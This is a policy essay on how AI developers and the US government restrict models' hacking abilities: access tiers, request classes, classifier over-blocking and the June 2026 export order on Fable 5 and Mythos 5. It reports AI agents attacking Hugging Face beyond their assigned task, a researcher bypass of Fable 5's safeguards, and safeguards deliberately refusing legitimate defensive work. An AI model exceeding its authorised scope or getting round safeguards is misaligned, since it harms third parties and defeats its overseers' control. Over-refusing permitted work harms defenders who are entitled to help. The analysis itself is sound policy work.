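After eighteen months, the absolute rule mainly hurts defenders. Attackers can download a model with the same ability and run it without permission, while a maintainer who uses the restricted model can't get that help. A marginal rule avoids this problem. The Diffusion Rule followed the same logic when it exempted closed models weaker than the best published one.

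The case at twelve months is harder because the other models are widely available, but their makers still block the hacking ability. Anthropic's draft scale measures an attacker's gain over the tools and information they already have access to, which suggests that an ability behind a working block shouldn't count as available. Otherwise, each company could justify dropping its own block by pointing to models whose makers still had theirs.

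A more general weakness of marginal rules is that they depend on the least careful developer. When one company releases an ability without safeguards, the baseline moves for everybody, and cautious companies may then release it too. Marginal rules also let small improvements accumulate. If each new model is only slightly better than what is already available, none adds much on its own, but after two years attackers have far more than they started with. An absolute threshold would at some point have stopped these releases.

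A marginal rule also takes more work to apply, because a tester has to measure other developers' models too. The baseline can be uncertain. According to Epoch AI's review, experts still disagreed two months after Mythos Preview's release about whether it had found flaws that earlier models would have missed.

The comparison should also include cost. A commenter in the Hacker News thread estimated that it cost around $10,000 for the model to fully take over AISI's simulated network, though prices usually fall. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours, so a human expert would have to charge $500 an hour to cost as much. On that rough figure, the model added little for a gang that already employed skilled hackers but a great deal for someone with money and no skills.

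An absolute threshold seems safer for writing exploits while the best models are well ahead of those anyone can download. Anthropic's marginal rule is easier to justify for finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at this and defenders have the most to gain from it. Either way, someone has to repeat the comparison every few months.

### Defensive uses and abilities nobody tested

A capability test can't separate attack from defence, however well its designers choose the tasks. Of the fifteen or so benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, only one explicitly measures defensive work, a Microsoft test of how well a model turns reports about attackers into rules for detecting them. More such tests would help regulators see what defenders would lose from a restriction, but they wouldn't produce a group of models that are good at defence and bad at attack, because the same general improvements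 raise both scores.

In some cases the defensive benefit comes directly from the dangerous skill. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at exploiting flaws, since exploiting a suspected flaw proves that it is real. The security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks noted that the model could chain several minor bugs into a serious attack. This helped them decide which minor bugs to fix. If a developer trained the exploit skill out of the model to get below a threshold, customers who use it for defense would lose these benefits.

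The tests also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Most of the benchmarks in the index involve breaking into prepared systems or writing exploits for flaws that people had already found. Test designers like such tasks because they know what a correct answer looks like, and it is much harder to write a test for a discovery that no one has made.

A model with a modest score for taking over simulated networks could still weaken the encryption that real networks rely on. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found, and The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop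 new attacks.

A rule can allow for surprises by letting someone act on evidence from outside the test. The European Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold works this way. So does Anthropic's draft scale, which lets assessors raise the calculated rating but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if a model has discovered a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. But a developer can then pass every listed test and still face a restriction it had no way to predict.

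## Restricting access by user and by request

A capability test does not distinguish a hospital's security team from a gang trying to extort the hospital, since both need a model that is good at breaking into computers. A company that hosts its model can also check who the user is and what they are asking for. It then has to judge the user's purpose, including whether a particular customer means to break into somebody else's computer. Anthropic's reasons for building Mythos Preview are irrelevant to that judgment.

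Export law also restricts sales based on the buyer and the intended use, alongside its control lists. Whether the EU's Article 5 catch-all applies depends partly on what a foreign buyer plans to do with a surveillance tool. The American license exception ACE does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use a tool without the system owner's permission. But an exporter mostly has to decide before the goods leave. A company hosting a model can correct a mistake about a customer much more easily, because it can screen every request and close an account at any time.

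### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched this programme in February 2026. Anyone can use its general models, which have safeguards against risky security requests. People who show that they are defenders get fewer refusals. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. Individuals could prove their identity through an automated check.

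The tiers have changed several times since. In May there were three: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI recommended the second to most defenders for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. That tier still blocked credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber was for penetration testing and for red teaming, in which specialists simulate an attack on an organisation that has agreed to it.

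In August the programme became two tiers of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider effort to supply defenders with models and tools. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that Daybreak Blue gives approved users a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the separate systems that screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to find unknown flaws, chain exploits and refuse less often. The company measured how often each version responded to advanced requests, such as to bypass a login or gain higher privileges on a machine.

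| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening systems made almost no difference to these requests, because OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse them. Blue therefore helps people whose ordinary defensive work the screening had blocked by mistake, while penetration testers need Red. GPT-5.6 Sol has the skill, since it did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on the standard version of ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for Chrome's code engine.

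The third row shows that people with access to the previous cyber model still had more than two in five of these requests refused. Security researchers had complained about this. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models generally.

Applicants to either tier must verify their identity, sign legal attestations, and accept monitoring and limits on what they may use the model for. Since 1 September, OpenAI has also required individual members to use hardware security keys, small devices that prevent anyone from logging in with a stolen password alone.

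In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "critical", the top cyber rating in its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (ITmedia NEWS, 2026) reports that the company limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open the model's advanced cyber functions in stages through Daybreak. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised vulnerability research, followed on 5 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that a select group of Red customers got it first, and that by default their programs can reach it only from approved networks. OpenAI planned to extend it to all Red customers within weeks.

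### Project Glasswing and the Fable/Mythos split

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos Preview, started with about 50 organisations. In early June Anthropic added another 150, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

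In its announcement *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. A week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch, which partly explains the release. Anthropic had probably also wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but settled for strong ones.

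Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Safety classifiers screen requests to Fable 5 and its answers. When they block a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic also trained the model to decline dangerous requests, and it looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at launch only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Anthropic therefore limited public use mainly by screening requests, and limited use of Mythos 5 mainly by choosing who had access.

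Organisations outside Glasswing could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for vetted teams. In October Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) states that every tier includes the company's most capable models, whose public versions "block most cyber work". The Korean news report *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026) describes who each tier is for.

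| Level | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public | General models with screening of security requests | General models that block most security work |
| Defence | Daybreak Blue: organisations and individuals doing defensive work | Defence access: public bodies, companies and universities that run security centres or analyse vulnerabilities |
| Attack testing | Daybreak Red: penetration testers, red teams and vulnerability researchers | Red-team access: simulated attacks, but no work that could cause damage on a large scale |
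| Critical infrastructure | A separate group within Daybreak Red | Specialised access: a few organisations that test the protections of power grids, aviation, telecoms, bank transfers and government networks |

Glasswing members moved to specialised access without a new application. New applicants have to pass a check that Anthropic carries out with the US government.

### Anthropic's four classes of request

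To decide what Fable 5 should block, Anthropic divides security requests into four classes.

| Class | Principle | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps attackers far more than defenders, is openly criminal, or could do very great harm | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware, hiding from antivirus software | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Could do serious harm, but security professionals do it every day | Penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining higher privileges | Block until there are better ways to limit it to trustworthy users |
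| Low-risk dual use | Usually serves defence | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Improves security with little or no chance of abuse | Secure coding, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The user's identity and authority matter most for high-risk dual use. Anthropic writes that the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". It concedes that defenders regularly use some techniques in the prohibited class, such as evading detection to test a client's monitoring, but it blocks these regardless of who the user is because they are so common in real attacks.

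Some of the boundaries separate tasks that are part of the same routine work. Working out what a piece of malware does is benign and debugging it is prohibited, but an analyst may need to repair a broken sample before they can run it and see what it does.

Requests to find vulnerabilities are harder to classify because the class depends on marginal capability, meaning whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. A request to look for bugs in a file doesn't reveal how obscure the bugs are. Classifiers can also check the answer, but then they have to estimate what the other models would have found.

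### One request from four senders

Suppose someone asks a model to break into a hospital's remote-login server and obtain administrator rights. Anthropic classifies this as high-risk dual use. Whether anyone should help depends on facts that aren't in the request. The last column of the table assumes an access tier for penetration testers, like the tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Who sends it | Authority | Should the model help? | Fable 5 | Vetted tier |
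|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tester the hospital has hired | The contract names the server | Yes | Blocks | Helps |
| The same tester | The server belongs to a supplier that hasn't agreed | No | Blocks | Probably helps |
| A thief using the tester's account | None | No | Blocks | Helps unless monitoring catches it |
| A stranger | None | No | Blocks | No access |

Fable 5 gives the right result for three of the four senders, but only because it refuses everyone. The vetted tier corrects the mistaken refusal of the hired tester but risks two new mistakes. An identity check shows that the tester is a real person with a real job, but not who owns the server or whether the owner has agreed. A legal attestation is only the tester's word, although a false one might make it easier to take the tester to court.

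A host could ask for the contract, but reading one before every job would be slow. It could also require the server's owner to prove control of the machine, for instance by placing an agreed code on it, as website owners do when they apply for a security certificate. That would work for the hospital's server. It would be less practical for a researcher studying software that runs on millions of other people's machines, though such a researcher can usually test a private copy.

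A model can also exceed what an honest user has authorised. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on an assigned task. No user had asked them to, so checking users would not have prevented it. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI built a test that gives the model a difficult assignment, surrounds it with other services that are deliberately easy to break into, and counts an attack on any of them as a violation. Riley reports that without safety instructions GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and that OpenAI observed none with the instructions.

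That is a big improvement on a test designed to be tempting. But OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that stays within the scope "that researchers set". If a tester falsely lists the supplier's server as part of the job, a model that follows that scope will attack the server.

### The safety margin

Classifiers sometimes allow harmful requests and block harmless ones. Anthropic therefore sets Fable 5's classifiers to allow only requests that look clearly safe, which means blocking some that are probably harmless. It calls these extra blocks the "safety margin". The margin contains many benign requests and much of the low-risk class. It also gives some protection when a user gets slightly past the classifiers, because the first requests to get through are probably harmless. At launch, Fable 5 had a much larger margin than Anthropic's earlier models, and it blocked still more requests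 after the government intervened in June.

The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless requests a wider margin blocks for each additional harmful one it stops. Suppose 1,000 of a million security requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, a classifier might block 90% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. It would then miss 100 harmful requests and block about 20,000 harmless ones. With a wider margin, it might block 99% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, missing only 10 harmful requests but blocking about 100,000 harmless ones. The wider margin would stop 90 more harmful requests but block roughly 80,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 900 for each additional harmful request stopped.

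These numbers are invented, but the ratio will look bad whenever attackers are a small minority of users. It may be worth accepting if one of those 90 requests could have produced a working attack on a power grid. If all 90 would only have found flaws that free scanners detect, the margin has frustrated many defenders without improving security.

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5 would divert fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model. Defenders can learn very little from this figure, because most sessions have nothing to do with security. If 4% of sessions involved security work and the safeguards diverted all of them, the reported figure would still be true.

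Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, had an experience closer to that extreme. In his first tests, the safeguards sent routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic classes incident response as benign. One person's early tests can't establish an error rate, but a rate measured among security workers would be much more useful than the overall figure. Diverting a request is milder than refusing it, since Opus 4.8 is capable and may well be good enough for reading logs.

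Vetting users can reduce the number of harmless requests that classifiers block as a safety margin. If a company has good reason to trust a group of customers, harmful requests from them should be rarer, so it can relax the classifiers for that group alone.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The vetted programmes have found many vulnerabilities. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by the June expansion. The total from April to July was over 129,000, of which Anthropic rated 33,000 as high-risk. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the kernel of one popular operating system that could give an attacker higher privileges. An early research campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high-severity, and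 Mozilla has already fixed many of them.

Mozilla may not be typical. When Anthropic launched further programmes for defenders in October, it wrote that Glasswing hadn't yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", although finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever (Anthropic, 2026). It also described severe shortages of resources among open-source developers and defenders of critical infrastructure. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that outside experts see fixing vulnerabilities as the bottleneck.

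This weakens the argument that restricting access gives defenders time to patch. Logan Graham's shortest estimate for rivals to catch up was six months, which had already passed by October. Admitting more organisations could lengthen the queue of unrepaired flaws if they mostly report flaws in software that a few volunteers maintain. A list of those flaws would also be very useful to anyone who stole it.

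Anthropic first put $4 million into open-source security, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. It later added a fund that offers $35 million in credits for using its models, partly to patch flaws in widely used projects, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. Credits pay for computing, but a maintainer still has to check that a proposed patch works and doesn't break anything else.

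### Defenders who don't get in

A two-person security firm is less likely than a bank to meet strict entry conditions, even if its work is just as legitimate. OpenAI accepts individuals. Anthropic invites "qualifying security professionals" to apply, but the Korean report describes even the lowest tier as meant for public bodies, companies and universities, so it is unclear where independent researchers fit, though they have found many important security flaws.

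Small organisations can get some of the benefit without an account of their own. Anthropic's OSS Scanner gives open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. The maintainers receive the findings, and nobody has to decide whether to trust them with the ability to attack other software. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how OpenAI supplies its models to security companies, which build them into products that other organisations already use. Both approaches seem sensible for a clinic or a town council with no security staff, but they don't help a researcher who wants to pursue an unusual idea that no standard scan would cover.

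Glasswing has members outside the United States, but a foreign defender, such as a European grid operator, must now satisfy both an American company and the American government to get access. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration hasn't published its framework for advanced models, and that it is unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Foreign agencies therefore can't count on keeping their access when they plan their defences.

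### Who decides who is a defender

The companies mostly write the admission criteria themselves. Anthropic set the security conditions that Glasswing's new members had to meet. OpenAI prefers objective criteria and automated checks to choosing defenders individually, writing that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But OpenAI still has to write the criteria, and it chose the first group to receive GPT-6 Cyber.

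Both companies have commercial reasons to favour some applicants, such as large customers, and to be slow with others, such as firms that build competing products. No public evidence shows that either has done so, but a rejected applicant would have trouble proving such bias because a company can cite the risk of misuse. Published criteria, written reasons for refusals and an appeal to someone outside the company would help. So would accepting qualifications that the companies don't control. Governments already accredit penetration testers for sensitive work, as Britain does through its CHECK scheme.

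Letting a government make the whole decision about access would make the decision more accountable to that country's voters, but probably worse for everyone else. A government also has its own hackers and might prefer that some flaws stay unfixed.

### Stolen accounts and private data

A vetted account is worth stealing because it gives access to abilities that the public version blocks. Hardware keys make it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password, and restricting access to approved networks makes a stolen login less useful elsewhere. Neither measure stops a dishonest employee or an intruder who already controls an approved computer. To catch either one, the host has to notice unusual behaviour, which is difficult when the account is normally used to simulate attacks.

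Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their requests. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive cyber models might come with limits on this, because it needs to see how people use them. But a defender's requests can contain unpublished source code, details of a break-in or a list of unpatched flaws. A company that wants to use these models may have to let its AI supplier store this information and trust the supplier to keep it secure.

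In the same April announcement, OpenAI was particularly cautious about access through other companies' platforms, where it might know less about the user and the purpose. By August it was offering both Daybreak tiers through Amazon's cloud, according to its *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). This is consistent with its earlier caution if Amazon passes on enough information or does equally good checks itself, though each additional platform is another place where the checks can fail.

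### Published weights

None of these measures can be enforced on a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can run it without going through a host. The developer could require identification before each download, but the first person to receive a copy could pass it on.

Governments can't easily use customer checks to restrict open models. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on these models would oblige developers to identify their users, which would destroy the open access that defines them. It also argues that the controls would do little to prevent domestic misuse. Such controls would also hurt defenders, because an open model is the obvious choice for an organisation that can't get into a vetted programme or doesn't want to show its code to an AI company.

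Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". One possible chokepoint is the period before publication, when the developer holds the only copies. A government could require a capability test then and delay the release of any model that scores too high. The requirement would bind only developers the government can regulate, and several of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

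Restricting access to computing power is another option, because large models need expensive chips to run. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips does this, but it targets large-scale use by companies from countries such as China. It would not catch a criminal who rents only a few chips elsewhere to run a downloaded model.

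## The June 2026 US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export law to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could screen what people asked Fable 5 and choose which organisations used Mythos 5, but it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

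### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A person close to the company, quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. Within days, Amazon researchers reported that they could bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and their report reached the government.

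At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models within hours and left its other models running.

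In a second letter on 26 June, quoted by Tech Policy Press, Lutnick waived the licence requirement for use of Mythos 5 by a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable until he withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. It returned on 1 July with a stricter safety classifier. At the end of June, only a set of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the other Glasswing partners, although export law no longer required a licence for them.

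### The legal route

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The Commerce Department had often sent them to stop sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* finds the breadth of this one unprecedented. Earlier letters concerned particular customers, while this one covered every foreign national in the world.

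Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is 15 CFR 744.22, which regulates exports that could serve military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality, so even a Canadian hospital's security team needed a licence. He also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

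The other provision, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the government place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. In a letter dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties questioned Lutnick's use of the provision. They asked whether his department had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that the same section requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

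Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that "is informed" letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He may well be right about the letters, but that doesn't settle whether a control on emerging technology needs its own procedure.

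Commerce had few better options. The only control-list entry for model weights came from the Diffusion Rule, which the department had already abandoned. Sanctions law is broader in some respects, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict certain cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred sanctions on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and sanctions law would be an even weaker legal basis than export law, according to the Harvard Law Review.

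### Is using a hosted model an export?

The answer depends on what supposedly crosses the border. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model.

Export law applies most naturally to a model's weights, since they are the technology itself. But Fable 5's weights stayed on Anthropic's servers when customers used the model, so a control on the weights alone would have affected only foreign employees with access to them. Those employees may have included researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

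Treating access as an export is much harder. Inside the United States, the deemed-export rule applies when somebody "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user gets answers without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that BIS had issued several advisory opinions since 2009 treating cloud services as outside its controls.

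In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The House evidently thought that BIS lacked this power. One chamber's vote doesn't change the law, but Commerce would have had to explain why Congress needed to grant an authority the department already had.

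The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will argue that if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation, then access gives away part of the technology. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. The essay responds with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that computers run. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. The comparison helps only with access by foreigners inside the United States, because sending a program abroad is an ordinary export. A more general problem for Commerce is that its argument would cover most of the industry's products, because people can distil any strong hosted model.

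The remaining possibility is that the models' answers count as the export. Export law controls some know-how for building intrusion software. A model could give that know-how to a foreign user, in which case Anthropic would clearly have released something. But most of Fable 5's answers had nothing to do with hacking, and Lutnick restricted the models themselves. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would need a precautionary justification, namely that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers.

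Anthropic might also have invoked an exemption for software that is already widely disseminated. If Commerce argued that letting one person query a model releases it, then letting hundreds of millions of people query Fable 5 would look rather like publishing it. Commerce could then hardly object that the company had given the public access to the model but no copies of it.

It is unclear whether Lutnick meant to cover hosted access. IAPS notes that his letter applied to "the sending or taking of the model out of the United States". A company could read that as covering only the weights. Anthropic read it as covering use over the internet, which was sensible given the risk of criminal penalties. Cloud providers faced the same uncertainty about their own services, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

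Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the case after access returned, its lawyers say in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore never ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export.

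### Which test did the government apply?

Lutnick's controls applied to two named models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He did not claim that Anthropic had designed them for attacks, and he did not set a capability level above which a model would need a licence. IAPS points out that relying on the military-intelligence rule let him avoid creating a list entry with technical thresholds.

Taken literally, the controls were a user test based on nationality, and a crude one. If Anthropic had been able to keep Fable 5 running for Americans, an American criminal could still have used it lawfully, while a German penetration tester or one of Anthropic's own foreign engineers could not have.

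Officials' later explanations suggest that they were also judging the model's abilities and safeguards. Kessler told the House that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic's main announced change by then was a new classifier for Fable 5, which is separate from the model's weights, so the government seems to have assessed the finished service and not only the weights.

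That can't be the whole explanation, because the order also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately given Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and offered it only to vetted partners, and a way around Fable 5's safeguards was not new information about those partners. Mythos 5 was also the first of the two to return, for a list of organisations that the government trusted. The decision to restore access to it depended mainly on who the users were.

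The House members asked Lutnick whether the capability of concern was unique to one developer or model, whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, also had it, and whether the department had evaluated every model against the same standard.

Anthropic had run part of that comparison by the end of June. Three less capable models (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

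On a marginal test, then, the report gave very little reason to restrict Fable 5, since it showed nothing that people couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this result, and its account also covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. The flaws were known and relatively simple, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Weak models can find simple flaws, but that doesn't show whether the same bypass would have helped someone find flaws that only a model as strong as Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic concluded that the bypass exposed no such ability, but an official who had just heard about it could reasonably have wanted further tests.

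Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, it counts against the original order, because the old safeguards were in place on 12 June.

### The case for acting

Anthropic had warned for months about what its Mythos models could do. It describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. Anyone with a subscription who completely defeated those safeguards would have had that ability. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that officials inferred that if American researchers could bypass the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too.

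David Sacks, the former White House adviser, also defended the order as a last resort. In his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the bypass, and Anthropic then refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

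Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The House members asked when officials had first raised their concerns and when they had requested any voluntary fix. The dates matter because the order would be much easier to defend if it followed a week of refusals rather than an afternoon of phone calls.

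A private letter can also be legitimate because a public rule takes months and publishing the details of a working bypass would help attackers use it. But Lutnick did not need to withhold those details from Anthropic, since he could have shared them in confidence.

Few lawyers defended the order without reservations. Rozenshtein came closest, calling the legal framework "facially plausible" and contrasting it with the government's attempt earlier in the year to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he considers legally dubious. But he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he couldn't assess the choice of a military-intelligence provision. Some critics of the order accept that the government should have some power to restrict AI models. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be warranted, under clear rules and consistent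 standards. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute.

Warner also suspected that hostility to Anthropic had played a part. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. But OpenAI limited public access to its new GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration, according to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). By late June, Anthropic was no longer the only company under pressure, but it was the only one that had received an order with penalties attached.

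### Moussouris's comparison with Wassenaar

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, argues in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the June order repeated the mistake of 2013, when the Wassenaar text on intrusion software was so broad that it accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She says the June order also hurt defence while doing nothing to impede attackers. Moussouris helped the United States renegotiate the Wassenaar controls and sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department. Anthropic had privately shown her the research on Fable 5 and asked for her opinion.

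She argues that the researchers got ordinary defensive work from Fable 5, and that Anthropic couldn't remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing software. She also argues that foreign and open-weight models, which American export controls can't reach, would have the same abilities within months. A restriction would therefore take a tool away from people who obey the law, while attackers used other models.

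Many of her colleagues agreed. Alex Stamos, former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the order. More than 100 people signed it, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that AI had been producing working exploits at superhuman levels since 2025. They also noted that Fable 5's safeguards blocked so much basic defensive work that security professionals had joked about it on launch day.

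The signatories had good reason for their view of Fable 5 as the public could use it. But they were too dismissive of the underlying model, which had completed more than twice as many of Irregular's simulated attacks as Opus 4.8. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said open Chinese models weren't far behind Fable 5 in analysing security flaws. That may be true, but analysing a flaw is easier than exploiting it, and Mythos Preview's lead was clearest in exploits.

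The June order treated defenders much as the Wassenaar controls had. The 2013 definition applied whether or not a computer's owner had agreed to a test, and the June order applied regardless of what a foreign user wanted the model for. Uncertainty also led companies to do more than the wording clearly required. HP withdrew from a Tokyo hacking contest although no one had refused it a licence, and Anthropic cut off Americans whom the order didn't mention. Both times, the government eased the controls by letting approved recipients have the controlled item, without changing its description of that item.

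The two episodes differed, however, in how they defined what was controlled. The Wassenaar entries described a class of tools, so thousands of companies had to work out whether they sold one. Lutnick named two products, so other companies knew the order didn't apply to them, though they worried about whether their next model would be named.

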